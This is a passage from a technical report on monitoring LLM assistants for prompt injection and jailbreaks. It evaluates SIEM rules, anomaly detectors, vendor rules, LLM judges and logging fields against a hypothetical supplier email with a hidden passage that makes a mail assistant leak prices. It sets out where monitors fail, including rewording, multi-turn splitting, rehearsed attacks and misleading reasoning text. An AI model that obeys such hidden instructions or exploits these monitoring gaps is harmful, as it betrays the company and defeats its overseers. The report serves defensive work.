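Elastic treats the use of a stolen credential as a separate outcome and looks for it mostly in the audit logs of cloud services. One rule detects an AWS access token used from several addresses. Others detect rapid reading of many stored secrets in Kubernetes, a system that runs software across groups of machines. A team may therefore notice the use of a stolen key even if it missed the theft.

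The last outcome is a connection to an unusual destination, especially by a recently created program or an AI tool that has just encoded data. Lists of known bad addresses would have helped little at Hugging Face, because the agent communicated through ordinary public websites, which, as noze points out, have excellent reputations. Elastic's rules instead check whether this kind of program normally contacts that site.

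These are mostly the rule families that security teams already use, applied to AI tools and the machines that run them. Most of the agent's actions failed, according to Forlini, and some kinds of failure leave an explicit record that rules can detect. For example, Kubernetes can log requests it refuses, and Elastic has several rules for them. A failed prompt injection usually leaves no comparable record.

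Elastic also warns against exempting a program from these rules just because the company has approved it. A coding assistant legitimately installs packages and starts many processes, so a team may need to silence some noisy rules for it. Elastic would still keep the rules for the four outcomes on, because an attacker who misleads an approved assistant can exploit the company's trust in it.

Sources disagree about whether single events are enough to detect an attack. TechRadar's *The most dangerous attacker of the past year looked completely ordinary*, an opinion piece by a director at the data company Cribl, draws on Anthropic's study of 832 accounts banned for malicious cyber activity. The least capable attackers used about 16 distinct techniques on average and the most capable about 20, so the number of techniques is a poor measure of danger. The piece concludes that the order and timing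 of events carry more information. Elastic agrees that sequences help but considers rules based on them easier to evade than rules that look for a single durable outcome. The two positions are fairly close, because some events are more suspicious than others. Listing a company's accounts is something administrators do every day, whereas a web server opening a command shell is suspicious by itself.

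Elastic sells these rules, and it chose them after reading how the attack went. It says it does not claim complete coverage of what the agent tried, or of agents built to evade the rules. It also replayed the intrusion through its alert-correlation product using mock data, which can't show how often the product would raise alerts about harmless activity on a busy network. The rules also need records from hosts, Kubernetes and cloud accounts, and a company may have stopped collecting some of those records to save money.

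### The mail assistant again

None of the four outcomes occurs in the mail case. The orchestration code was already running when the supplier's email arrived, and it processes the hidden passage without starting another program. The assistant reads contracts but no keys, uses only its own account from its usual server, and sends its reply to a familiar supplier.

Elastic's rule "Connection to Common Large Language Model Endpoints" would match part of this activity. It fires when a program contacts a well-known model provider, which the purchasing assistant may do hundreds of times a day. Elastic recommends using the rule to learn what normal model traffic looks like and to add context to other alerts, not to detect an attack.

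The manufacturer might narrow the gap slightly by adding a decoy contract, with an invented supplier and a price that appears nowhere else, and searching outgoing mail for that price. This would work only if the company scans the bodies of its emails and the assistant happens to quote the decoy. An attacker who asks about one named competitor would avoid the decoy without trying.

### Bypasses with and without a visible consequence

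Whether existing rules can help depends on what the model does after the bypass. Some bypasses lead to an event on a host, on the network or involving a credential. In others, the harm is entirely in the text the model produces or in a business action it is permitted to take. The examples below are hypothetical, except for the omitted message, which comes from the injection competition run by Dziemian and colleagues.

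| What the misled model does | Where the harm lies | What an existing rule could match |
|---|---|---|
| A coding agent runs a command planted in a file it was asked to review | Host | An unexpected child process |
| An agent finds a cloud key and uses it from another machine | Credential | Access to the key file; a new address using the key |
| An agent uploads documents to an unfamiliar site | Network | An unusual destination |
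| The purchasing assistant quotes competitors' prices to a supplier | Permitted email | None of the four outcomes |
| A mail assistant marks an urgent message as read and omits it from a summary | Text and a permitted action | None of the four outcomes |
| A finance agent approves a false invoice within its spending limit | Permitted payment | None of the four outcomes; perhaps a fraud check in the payment system |
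| A chatbot gives a user instructions it was meant to refuse | Text | None of the four outcomes |

Whether existing rules can catch a bypass depends on what the AI does afterwards, not on the attack technique. If the hidden passage in the supplier's email had told the purchasing assistant to upload the contracts to a website, and the assistant had a tool for doing so, the upload would have produced a network event that a rule could match. An assistant that can only read documents and write emails is safer in most respects than an agent that can run commands, but its failures are harder to see. Running commands gives an attacker more ways to do harm, though many of them leave a trace in ordinary logs.

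Some bypasses become visible later. If a chatbot reveals a password, the reply itself is only text, but the person who received it may log in from a new country the next day. The supplier in the mail case doesn't need to touch the manufacturer's network again. It can quote a slightly lower price than its competitors in the next round of bidding, and the purchasing department may not suspect anything.

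This difference also limits what incident counts can show. Companies tend to discover, and so can report, the bypasses that end in a stolen key or an unusual connection. That may partly explain why so few prompt injections are on record. We can infer very little from that number about how often assistants send information they shouldn't to a legitimate address.

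## How well rules written for LLM telemetry perform

If a company's gateway sends a record of each LLM interaction to the SIEM, rules no longer have to depend on traces in other systems. The gateway that Alshammari and Alsaleh built records the session, prompt length, response time, whether the model refused, which tools it called and the source of any retrieved text. Familiar kinds of rule can use these fields. For example, a threshold rule can count refusals much as Elastic's rule counts failed logins, and an anomaly rule can build a baseline of normal responses.

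Alshammari and Alsaleh also measured how many attacks such rules detect and how many harmless prompts they flag. The headline results look good, but some probably don't measure what the paper claims, and the false alarms would overwhelm analysts at a busy company.

### Four rules and an anomaly detector

A keyword filter at the gateway, in front of Phi-3 Mini, serves as the baseline. Four rules in Elastic's SIEM then examine events over a rolling window of 60 seconds:

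- The override rule fires when a session contains more than three phrases that tell the model to disregard its instructions.
- The refusal rule fires when a session's refusal rate is more than two standard deviations from the baseline, because someone testing the model's limits tends to collect refusals.
- The token rule fires when the token count exceeds 1.5 times the rolling median, which may mean that someone is stuffing the prompt with text.
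- The source rule fires when high-risk document sources appear in more than two sessions.

The last component is a one-class support vector machine, an anomaly detector trained here on 1,200 interactions, all harmless. It reduces each interaction to seven numbers: the token count, the entropy of the response (roughly, how varied its text is), whether the model refused, how long it took, the number of keyword matches, a score from an external classifier and a risk score. During training, it draws a boundary around most of the harmless interactions, and it later flags anything far enough outside. It scores each interaction separately, so unlike most of the rules, it doesn't need an attacker to try repeatedly.

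Alshammari and Alsaleh ran 900 malicious and 200 benign prompts through the system. Each stage below includes the ones before it.

| Stage | Attacks detected (of 900) | False alarms (of 200) |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter | 486 (54%) | 6 (3%) |
| With the four SIEM rules | 567 (63%) | 14 (7%) |
| With the anomaly detector | 729 (81%) | 22 (11%) |

The rules added 81 detections. The refusal rule accounted for 41 of them, the override rule for 28, the token rule for 7 and the source rule for 5. The source rule is the only one aimed at indirect injection, and it would have missed the supplier's email, which came from a trusted source and appeared in a single session.

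The anomaly detector added 162 detections, twice as many as the four rules combined, with the same number of extra false alarms. In about three quarters of these detections, the response was unusually varied and took the model unusually long to produce.

### Problems with the test

Alshammari and Alsaleh report that the full system cut the attack success rate from 46% in the first stage to 37% in the second and 19% in the third. They define this rate as the share of malicious prompts that produce a harmful output, and they count a refusal as a failed attack. The three rates equal the shares of attacks that the system failed to detect (414, 333 and 171 out of 900).

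The two measures would agree only if Phi-3 Mini complied with every attack the system missed and with none that the system detected. This is very unlikely, so the "success rate" is almost certainly the miss rate.

An alert can't change a response the model has already given. The anomaly detector uses the response's entropy and the time the model took, so it can't score an interaction until the model has answered. Alshammari and Alsaleh describe the telemetry as passive, so their figures don't measure whether the monitoring prevented any harmful output.

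The malicious prompts are a bigger problem. Alshammari and Alsaleh took them from the public dataset CySecBench and report 180 prompts of each of five types: direct injection, indirect injection, text encoded to get past filters, attempts to override the system prompt, and role-play. But *CySecBench* (Wahréus, Hussain and Papadimitratos, 2025) describes ten categories, all of them subjects such as cloud attacks, malware and network attacks. The prompts are plain requests for help with a cyberattack. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of such datasets, describes the same ten categories.

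Wahréus and colleagues left out jailbreak techniques so that researchers could use the prompts to test their own jailbreaks. They warn against using prompt injection datasets for this purpose because those prompts already contain a technique.

Alshammari and Alsaleh may have rewritten the prompts to fit the five types, but they don't say so in their paper. If they used the prompts as published, none contained an indirect injection, and the override and source rules should have had almost nothing to match. Yet they credit those two rules with 33 detections. They also attribute 68% of the keyword filter's misses, or about 280 prompts, to role-play and hypothetical framing, although the role-play category supposedly held only 180. Some of the prompts may not be attacks. When Wahréus and colleagues checked 500 by hand, they judged 29 harmless or nonsensical.

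The rules' results also depend on how the prompts were sent. Three of the four rules count or compare events over a minute, but the paper doesn't explain how the 1,100 separate prompts were grouped into sessions or how quickly they were sent. Since 82% of the prompts were malicious, refusals could easily have piled up within a minute in a way they wouldn't at a company where nearly all prompts are harmless.

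Alshammari and Alsaleh also warn that their thresholds may not suit larger models, since they used only one small model. They did not test attackers who adapt to the detector, though they expect such attackers to struggle without knowing its training data and threshold. Their expectation is not very reassuring, because adapted attacks got past most of the published defences that Nasr and colleagues tested.

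The study shows that a gateway can send structured records to a SIEM and that alerts can follow within seconds. However, its detection counts may mostly measure how well the system detects requests for hacking help. Many companies would want to know about those requests too, but a system that detects them may still miss a hidden passage in an email.

### What an 11% false positive rate means

In the final stage, 97.1% of the alerts were correct. This figure, called precision, depends heavily on the share of prompts that are attacks. Because 900 of the 1,100 prompts were attacks, a detector that flagged every prompt would have had a precision of 82%. Alshammari and Alsaleh acknowledge that attacks are much rarer in real traffic and warn readers not to treat the precision as a forecast.

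They do forecast the workload, however. They calculate that at 10,000 queries a day, a false positive rate of 11% would produce about 110 false alarms a month. This is an arithmetic error. Eleven percent of 10,000 is 1,100 false alarms a day, or about 33,000 a month, which is 300 times their estimate.

The error undermines their case for deployment. They allow 15 minutes to review each false alarm and estimate 27.5 hours of work a month. With the corrected number, it is about 275 hours a day, enough to occupy 34 analysts full time. They would send medium-severity alerts in a daily batch, which would spare analysts interruptions but not reduce the number of alerts to read. They also expect tuning to lower the rate to between 5% and 7% within a month, which would still mean 500 to 700 false alarms a day.

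Almost none of these alerts would be real. Suppose that ten of the 10,000 daily queries are attacks. The system detects 81% of them, or 8.1 on average, and flags 11% of the 9,990 harmless queries, or about 1,099. The share of alerts that are right is then:

8.1 / (8.1 + 1,099) = 0.7%

An analyst would have to review about 137 alerts to find one attack. The same calculation for each stage shows how much more review the extra detections require.

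| Stage | Precision in the test | False alarms a day | Precision with ten attacks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter | 98.8% | 300 | 1.8% |
| With the four SIEM rules | 97.6% | 699 | 0.9% |
| With the anomaly detector | 97.1% | 1,099 | 0.7% |

Precision barely changes in the test but falls by more than half under the more realistic mix. For half of the alerts to be correct, the system could raise only 8.1 false alarms a day, a false positive rate of 0.08%. Its false positive rate would have to be about 136 times lower, without the system missing any more attacks.

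This estimate assumes ten attacks a day. At 100 a day, about 7% of alerts would be right, and at one a day, less than 0.1% would be. The 11% rate is also uncertain because it comes from only 200 prompts. The true rate for similar prompts could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 16%, but even 7% would be far too high.

Real alert queues are similarly lopsided. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) reviews about 73,000 security alerts triggered by employees' AI tools and agents. It classes 94.1% as noise, 5.8% as genuine risks, such as an agent running with its safeguards off, and 0.02% (about 15 alerts) as real attacks. Most of the alerts came from conventional rules triggered by coding agents, so the figures don't measure how well prompt rules perform. But they suggest that a team adding prompt rules would add their alerts to a queue that is already mostly noise.

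### Detectors with fewer false alarms

Several newer detectors have false alarm rates far below 11%, and a gateway could send their scores to the SIEM. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026) describes one that stays close to a conventional rule. It is a proxy that matches patterns in a conversation and combines the weight of the most suspicious kind of match with how often matches recur. In a test on 10,654 conversations, it detected 534 of 588 attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless conversations. At those rates, a system with ten attacks in 10,000 conversations a day would still produce about 120 false alarms a day, and only 7% of its alerts would be right.

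Adding up suspicion over a conversation works only if individual turns look suspicious. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested a monitor that scores each turn for harmfulness and raises an alarm when the running total climbs, against attacks that split a harmful request into polite pieces. The monitor raised an alarm in 12% of conversations that ended in a successful jailbreak and 15% of those that didn't. Some of the second group may have been failed attacks, but an alarm that is more common when no jailbreak succeeds is of little use to an analyst.

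For agents such as the mail assistant, the text to check is whatever the tools return. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compared fifteen small detectors on such text, using two sets of simulated agent tasks and an older benchmark of emails, tables and code. At a 1% false positive rate, the detector PIGuard caught 95% of the injections in the older benchmark but 2% in one of the agent sets. At its default threshold, it classified a message confirming a password change as an attack with complete confidence.

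The best detector caught 82% of injections on one agent set and 100% on the other, again at 1% false positives. Its developers had trained it on text that resembles an agent's inputs, and Liu concludes that this resemblance explains the scores better than any general ability to spot injections. Detectors that raised many false alarms on one agent set usually did so on the other, but detection rates on one set were a poor guide to rates on the other. A security team can therefore estimate a detector's false alarm rate by running it on the team's own harmless logs, but can't assume that a published detection rate will hold for its own agent. Liu also used fixed attacks, so an attacker who adapts would do better.

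Several of the detectors raised no false alarms on 1,533 harmless tool outputs. But a detector with a true false-alarm rate of 0.2%, more than twice the 0.08% calculated above, could produce the same result by luck. To confirm a rate as low as 0.08%, a team needs many thousands of harmless examples. An agent also reads several tool outputs per request, so the detector has several chances to raise a false alarm on each request.

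At least one system has flagged less than 0.08% of production traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes Anthropic's filter against requests for dangerous knowledge, such as help with chemical or biological weapons. A detector that needs little compute reads the model's internal activations as it writes and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier that needs more. Anthropic ran the system on real queries for a month without blocking any, and it flagged 0.05% of them. People paid to break the system found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts.

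A company can't simply copy this approach, because a customer who reaches a model through a provider's service can't normally read the model's internal numbers. The filter also covers a narrow set of subjects that few employees ever ask about, which makes a low false positive rate much easier to achieve. That would be harder for a filter covering confidential prices, which purchasing departments discuss routinely.

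### Rules that vendors ship

Splunk's *Ollama Suspicious Prompt Injection Jailbreak* rule treats slow requests as possible jailbreaks because, according to Splunk, elaborate attack prompts take a model longer to process. The query extracts the source address, web path, status code and response time from the Ollama server's log, but does not examine prompts. The rule fires when a single source makes more than 170 requests in a ten-minute period that each take more than 30 seconds.

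To reach that number, a source has to keep at least eight slow requests running at once for the whole ten minutes. This looks much more like a batch job or an attempt to overload the server than a person trying to bypass a model's guardrails through conversation. One carefully written prompt would produce a single log line and would not trigger the rule, however long the model took to respond.

The rule also seems unfinished. It labels a result "critical" if the source made more than 50 slow requests, so every result past the 170-request threshold is critical and the lower severity levels can never apply. Perhaps someone raised the threshold without updating the labels. According to its description, the rule covers Ollama's own chat address, but the query doesn't search for it. Splunk marks the rule as experimental, ships it switched off and lists its tests as failing, so it would be unfair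 to treat it as a finished product. The rule belongs to Splunk's *Suspicious Ollama Activities* group, which is also meant to detect attempts to extract information and unusual user behaviour.

Elastic's rules for Amazon Bedrock use more informative fields, because Bedrock's guardrails return a verdict. *AWS Bedrock Guardrails Detected Multiple Violations by a Single User* fires when a user has more than one recorded violation. *AWS Bedrock Guardrails Detected Multiple Policy Violations Within a Single Blocked Request* (2024) looks for one request that breaks several policies. Elastic gives this second rule low severity and lists honest misunderstandings and overly strict policies as likely causes of false positives. Both rules can reveal a user who repeatedly triggers the filter, but neither can fire on an attack that the filter allowed.

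*AWS Bedrock Invocations without Guardrails Detected by a Single User* (2024) may be the most dependable of Elastic's Bedrock rules because it doesn't require interpreting any text. It fires when the same user makes several model calls within a minute with no guardrail attached, and the log records whether a guardrail was there. Someone testing a new model can set it off, but that is easy to check, and the security team may want to know about it anyway.

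Some rules also match keywords, and rewording defeats them as it does any pattern. *From Attack Simulation to SIEM Rule* shows another weakness. Its simulated jailbreak counts as a success when certain words appear in the model's response, but the rule generated from it searches for phrases typical of the attack. An analyst who receives the alert learns that somebody tried a known jailbreak but still has to find out whether it worked.

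### Refusals and failed calls

A run of refusals is probably the most useful signal for a counting rule in LLM telemetry. Detecting it requires no list of attack phrases, and someone who tries one wording after another on a company chatbot will usually get several refusals in a row. The refusal rule's 41 detections are consistent with this, though the doubts about the test prompts apply to them too.

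The count's accuracy depends on how well the gateway recognises refusals. Ayenson's *Embedding Security in LLM Workflows* gives sample Elastic queries that search responses for stock apologies, and calls the simplest one "very brittle". A slightly better version requires at least two matches in a day. It groups matches by the connection to the model, though Ayenson points out that a user identifier would allow counting by person. Without one, the query can't distinguish one employee with a hundred refusals from a hundred employees with one each.

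*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) compared a keyword check and GPT-4 with human experts at identifying successful jailbreaks in 100 pairs of prompts and responses. The keyword check agreed with the experts 62% of the time and marked 53% of the harmless responses as jailbreaks. GPT-4 agreed with them 92% of the time and wrongly marked 5% of the harmless responses. If a provider reports refusals in a separate field, as Anthropic does, a team needs text matching only for the refusals that the field misses.

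Even a perfect count of refusals measures only failed attempts, since the refusals stop once an attacker finds wording that works. A team could adapt Elastic's login rule to look for several refusals followed by an answer in the same session. This would at least point the analyst to the response most worth reading. It would also fire when a user gives up and asks about something else, so somebody would still have to compare the refused requests with the answered one.

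Rules based on failed calls work in much the same way. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Detected Multiple Validation Exception Errors by a Single User* fires when one user's requests cause more than three validation errors in a time window. The invalid requests may come from someone probing the service or from a bug in a developer's code. A failed tool call is often more informative. If an assistant that normally reads one supplier's contracts suddenly tries to open a folder it has no access to, something has changed the task it is carrying out.

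An attacker can avoid both signals by rehearsing on a similar model elsewhere and arriving with an email that works the first time.

### Language models as judges of logged conversations

A second language model can try to judge what a rule can't, such as whether a reply contains something it shouldn't. It receives a logged conversation and a set of criteria and returns a verdict, which the SIEM can treat like any other field. Published error rates vary widely with the task and the judging model's setup.

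In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) examined the automatic judge built into a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders. People read the transcripts in full to establish what had gone wrong. In one batch they found nine recurring problems, of which the judge caught two. In another they confirmed 23 defects, and the judge caught none. These were quality faults, not attacks, and the conversations came from a generator built to produce difficult cases, so the rates don't transfer directly to security monitoring.

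In a set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125, so it had often noticed a problem. But its scoring form had only three categories: understanding the customer's intent, keeping to the brand's tone, and personalisation. It filed 113 of 114 notes about order confirmations and shopping carts under tone. The pass-or-fail check that the company relied on did not use the scores and failed only on crashes and a few fixed conditions. The reason for these misses seems relevant because a security team could easily repeat the mistake by forwarding a judge's overall score to the SIEM without its written reasons.

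*PROBE* (2026) found the opposite error, too many false alerts. A model judged whether agents had broken written policies in 207 cases on which human annotators agreed. It reported violations in 77% of the cases, and the humans in 20%. It caught 38 of the 42 real violations, but it also flagged 121 of the 165 cases without one, so only 24% of its alerts were right. If one case in a thousand were an attack, the same error rates would produce about 800 false alerts for each correct one, which would be worse than having no judge.

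A judge makes more sense as a second stage, after rules or a cheap detector have picked out the cases worth reading. Suppose a judge with GPT-4's error rates on jailbreak responses reviewed the 1,107 daily alerts from the earlier calculation. It would forward about 53 false alarms and seven real attacks, so about 12% of the remaining alerts would be real attacks. This assumes the judge is as accurate on the alerts as on the test pairs, but it would probably be less accurate, because the alerts have already confused one detector.

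Some evidence suggests that having an LLM review what rules find works for conventional alerts. In the simulations described in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), carefully tuned rules grouped related events, and Gemini 4 then reviewed the results. It removed 56% to 75% of the false positives without discarding any attack the rules had found. The full pipeline caught 61% of attacks with about six false positives a day and cost roughly a dollar a day in model fees. In other pipelines, Gemini models discarded many real attacks along with the false positives, and the share of attacks detected fell from 53% to between 30% and 41%. The tuned rules had given the model more of the evidence for each attack, which probably explains much of the difference.

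Systems that monitor LLM telemetry now divide the work in the same way. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that a low-compute detector inside the model, backed by a language model in fewer than 10% of cases, missed fewer harmful requests than the language model alone. Google DeepMind has used this research in its defences against cyber misuse, but the techniques did little to stop attackers who adapt. In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026) use rules to select an agent's planned actions, and a model checks each one against the agent's earlier steps before it runs. Their system flagged every attack run in two simulated case studies and used over 80% fewer tokens than auditing everything. They refined the rules and the model's instructions on training data from these settings, so a new kind of attack could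 well evade detection more easily.

OpenAI has used a model-based monitor at a much larger scale. Over five months, the monitor reviewed tens of millions of sessions of OpenAI's internal coding agents, IT Brief UK reports. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from OpenAI's own tests, and no conversation in real use triggered an alert of the highest severity. A security team can manage an alert rate this low. OpenAI also reports that the monitor caught every incident that employees had reported separately. But employees report only what they notice, so this check can't reveal failures that both they and the monitor missed.

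A judge also needs the right material to compare. The ordering agent's judge often missed wrong prices because it did not check them against the customer's cart. In the mail case, a judge that received only the reply would also lack the material it needed, and a judge that also received the supplier's email would have to resist the instructions hidden in it. A gateway that sends the SIEM only token counts, response times and refusal flags gives a judge no text to assess.

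## Recording inputs, outputs and guardrail decisions

Anyone who reviews the mail case needs the model's input and output text. The orchestration code calls the model to choose a search, to draft the reply and to request that the mail tool send it. Each of these three calls has a different prompt, so the application should write one record per call and put the same trace identifier in all three. A trace is the set of linked records that covers every step taken for one task.

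No single component has all the information the record needs. The gateway receives the assembled prompt but not the information about which sentences came from the supplier. The orchestration code has that information because it assembled the prompt. Only the program that displays or sends the answer can log what reached a person. The simplest arrangement is probably for the orchestration code to write the main record and for the other components to add their parts under the same identifier.

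### The model-call record

Each field in the table answers a question that an investigator would otherwise have to leave open.

| Field | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Time, trace identifier, conversation identifier | Which calls belong to the same task, and in what order? |
| User and application account | Whose request led to this call? |
| Complete assembled prompt, in order | What did the model receive? |
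| Origin of each part of the prompt | Did an instruction come from the operator, the user or an outsider? |
| System prompt version | Which rules did the operator give the model that day? |
| Tool definitions | Which actions could the model request? |
| Attachments | Did an instruction arrive in a file or an image? |
| Text before and after cleaning | Did someone conceal a passage, and did it still reach the model? |
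| Exact model version, provider and region | Which model answered, and had it recently changed? |
| Sampling parameters | How much could the answer vary from one run to the next? |
| Full output, including refusals and partial answers | What did the model write? |
| Stop reason and any error | Did the model finish, refuse, call a tool or get cut off? |
| Output as shown or sent, with links and images | What did the recipient get? |
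| Every guardrail decision | Which checks ran, and what did each one conclude? |

### What the model received

The clerk typed one harmless line, so a log of user messages is useless in the mail case. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines fields for the whole prompt. OpenTelemetry is an open project that sets common formats for software monitoring, and a "span" is its name for the record of one step. The conventions require messages to appear in the order the application sent them, but allow the logging software to filter or shorten them. Shortening is risky because the important passage in a long email thread can fall in the part that the software cuts. If a team must shorten prompts, the record should at least include the original length and mark the cut.

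OpenTelemetry's format gives each message a role, such as user, assistant or tool. These roles are too coarse for an investigation, because the supplier's email and the company's own contracts could both appear under "tool". If the application pastes the email into the user's message, the log attributes the supplier's words to the clerk. The orchestration code should label each part of the prompt with its source as it assembles the prompt. Documents need further fields, such as an identifier and a version.

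Logs should show which version of the system prompt was in use, because someone may have edited it the week before. A team can store each version once and put its identifier in every record. A hash of the text is safer than a version number, because developers sometimes change a prompt and forget to change its number. Teams can store tool definitions the same way, since the model reads those too. OpenTelemetry advises against recording tool definitions by default because they can be large.

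Applications usually clean text before adding it to a prompt, such as by converting a formatted email to plain text, removing odd characters or cutting quoted replies. Conversion to plain text removes the formatting that hid the supplier's passage. A log of only the cleaned text would therefore contain the passage but not show that anyone had hidden it, which is the best evidence of an attack. If the log held only the original, investigators couldn't tell whether cleaning had removed the passage before the model received it.

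Logs can easily omit attachments. According to AWS, Amazon Bedrock customers choose whether to log text, images, embeddings (numerical representations of content) or video. A company that logs only text may have no copy of an instruction that arrived in an image.

### Model version and settings

Applications often request a model by a general name, and the provider decides which exact version answers. OpenTelemetry defines separate fields for the model name in the request (e.g. "gpt-4") and the one in the response (e.g. "gpt-4-0613"). Investigators need the response name because the model may have changed even if the team changed nothing. The recorded provider can also be wrong, since several companies accept requests in OpenAI's format and logging software may record "openai" when another company's model produced the answer. The server's address helps identify the actual provider.

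Knowing the region also helps investigators find the right log. AWS stores Bedrock's prompt logs only in the account and region where the call took place, so an investigator who doesn't know the region may search the wrong log and find nothing.

Sampling parameters, such as temperature, control how random the model's word choices are. According to NVIDIA's *Span Reference*, NeMo Guardrails, a library that runs checks around a model, logs the temperature only if the application set one. If the field is missing, the provider's default applied, and the team has to look that up separately. Some services also accept a seed, a number that makes a repeated request more likely, but not certain, to give the same result. If an investigator repeats the supplier's request and gets a clean reply, the original reply may still have contained the prices.

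NeMo's default engine also records whether an answer came from a cache of earlier responses. If it did, the model did not process the request, and the investigator has to look for the call that first produced the answer.

### What the model wrote and what people received

A filter or display program can change the model's output, so the log should record both the original and the final version. IORails, the newer engine in NVIDIA's NeMo, records them separately when the operator turns on content logging. One field holds the text returned to the caller, which is a standard refusal message if a check blocked the request, and the record of the model call holds the model's original output. An investigator needs the original output to distinguish a blocked leak from an ordinary refusal, and the returned text to avoid reporting that leak as a breach.

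Refusals need their full text as well, because a yes-or-no flag can't represent a partial refusal.

Many applications display an answer in small pieces while the model is still writing it. NVIDIA notes that the stop reason and token counts come with the last piece. If the connection fails or a filter halts the answer, that piece may never arrive. The application should still save the text it has received, along with the time and cause of the interruption. It should also record how much of the text the user's screen had displayed, because a user can read a confidential price even if a filter removes it a second later.

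The record should keep the full address of every link and image in an answer, and note whether the application displayed, loaded or removed it. A plain-text copy of the answer would lose these addresses. Some applications load images automatically, which sends a request to the server named in the address. If the address contains text from the conversation, the server's owner receives that text.

### Reasoning text

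Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. How much of it a company can log depends on where the model runs. A company that runs a model with downloadable weights on its own machines, as Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2, can keep all the text the model generates. With a hosted model, the provider decides whether to pass on the full reasoning, a summary or only a count of the tokens used. NeMo's newer engine records that count when the provider supplies it, but its default engine doesn't.

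Logs should record the model's reasoning in its own field and label it as complete or a summary. If the reasoning is stored with the answer, a rule that searches answers for confidential prices will raise alerts about text that nobody outside the company received.

Reasoning text may not accurately explain a model's answer, even though it reads like an explanation. The model produces it in the same way as the answer, and nothing in that process checks the text against the computation that led to the answer. The text could omit a sentence that changed the answer, or discuss one that had no effect. The hidden passage is also in the prompt when the model writes its reasoning, so an attacker has some influence over the explanation that an investigator later reads.

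If the reasoning in the mail case referred to the supplier wanting a price comparison, that would be a good reason to read the supplier's email closely. It would not prove that the hidden passage caused the disclosure, because the model might have quoted the prices anyway after such a broad search. The passage could also have caused the disclosure without appearing in the reasoning. A better test is to run the same call many times with the passage and many times without it, which is possible only if the record contains the complete prompt and settings.

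### Guardrail decisions

For each check, the record should contain the policy and its version, the text examined, the score, the threshold and the resulting action. Microsoft's *Interface GuardrailDetails*, part of a package for recording what AI agents do, has fields for much of this, including the policy version, a reason for the decision, whether the guardrail altered the content and an event number for matching with a SIEM. But only the decision and the type of content or action checked are compulsory, so a record containing only "allow" and "model input" would be valid.

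Microsoft also supports findings with a risk category, a severity and a score. It recommends nesting each check's record under the model or tool call that the check protects. That way, if three filters examine the same draft, their decisions stay separate and attached to it.

Logging the score and threshold helps the team choose the right repair. If a filter gave the supplier's email 0.48 and blocks at 0.50, the team could consider a lower threshold. If the score was 0.02, the filter didn't recognise the passage at all, and a lower threshold would mostly add false positives. Some products return a category instead of a number. In AWS's *apply-guardrail*, the filter for prompt attacks reports its confidence as none, low, medium or high, along with the strength setting the customer chose. AWS does return numerical scores and thresholds for a different check, which tests whether an answer is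 relevant and supported by its source.

The action needs its own field because a filter can detect something and still let it through. Classmethod's *[アップデート] Amazon Bedrock Guardrails の検出アクションで Detect モードが利用可能になりました*, a Japanese post on Bedrock's detect-only guardrail mode, shows an example in which an insult filter reports high confidence and the action "NONE", and the model's answer ends normally. Logging only the action would hide the detection, while logging only the confidence level could suggest that the guardrail had blocked the text.

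Checks that passed are the hardest to log. AWS lets the caller ask for full results, which include filters that detected nothing, but not for word lists or custom text patterns. An application that attaches a guardrail to a model call can set the trace to disabled, enabled or "enabled_full", according to AWS's *GuardrailConfiguration*. AWS's *GuardrailTraceAssessment* says the trace can contain the model's output as well as the assessments of the input and output. AWS's *GuardrailAssessment* adds the guardrail's identifier and version. The version may not show which rules were applied, because AWS accepts "DRAFT" in place of a number, and a draft's contents can change.

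In NeMo's newer engine, a passing check leaves a record, but the field for "stopped the request" stays empty, so a SIEM rule that searches for "false" would find no passing checks. A missing record is more serious because it may mean that the check never ran, though it may also mean that nobody finished setting up the logging. NVIDIA warns that the engine silently discards every record if the application hasn't configured OpenTelemetry, and that one way of calling the checks never produces records.

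A recorded "allow" can also be wrong. Microsoft's sample code sets the decision to "allow" when it opens the record and may change it to "deny" after the evaluation. If the evaluation crashed, the record could still show "allow" even though no check had approved the request. A field recording whether the check finished would distinguish these records from actual approvals.

If the record includes the policies, an investigator of the mail case can tell within a minute that no check covered contract prices, so retraining the filter to do its existing job better would not help.

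### A sample record

The record below is for the second of the assistant's three calls, in which the model drafts the reply. All values are invented, and entries marked "stored" stand for the full text or a link to it.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Trace and call | mail-7f31, call 2 of 3 |
| Time | 17 November 2026, 09:42:08 UTC |
| User and account | Clerk 14; mail-assistant |
| Prompt, part 1 | System prompt, version 12; source: operator; stored |
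| Prompt, part 2 | Request to deal with new mail; source: clerk; stored |
| Prompt, part 3 | Email 88213; source: external supplier; original and cleaned text stored |
| Prompt, part 4 | Seven contracts; source: contract store; stored |
| Tool definitions | Version 5: search contracts, send mail |
| Attachments | None |
| Model | Requested: model-a; answered: model-a-2026-10-02 |
| Provider and region | Provider B, Ireland |
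| Settings | Temperature 0.2; limit of 1,000 output tokens |
| Output | Draft reply, 212 words; stored |
| Stop reason | Finished |
| Reasoning | Summary only; stored separately |
| Check 1 | Abusive language, policy version 3; score 0.01, threshold 0.80; allowed; completed |
| Check 2 | Payment card numbers, policy version 7; no match; allowed; completed |
| Shown or sent | Not shown to the clerk; passed unchanged to call 3 |

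The first and third calls need the same fields. The record of the tool call that sends the email needs other fields, such as the recipient and the permission the mail tool acted under.

### Why a length, a hash or a summary is not enough

Full prompts take up space, and because they contain confidential text, whether a company should keep them at all is partly a question of privacy. A smaller alternative is to log the length of each prompt, as Alshammari and Alsaleh's gateway does. Length can reveal an unusually large request, but it can't distinguish an email with a routine question from an attack of the same length. In the mail case, the contracts would make up most of the prompt, so a hidden sentence or two would hardly change the total.

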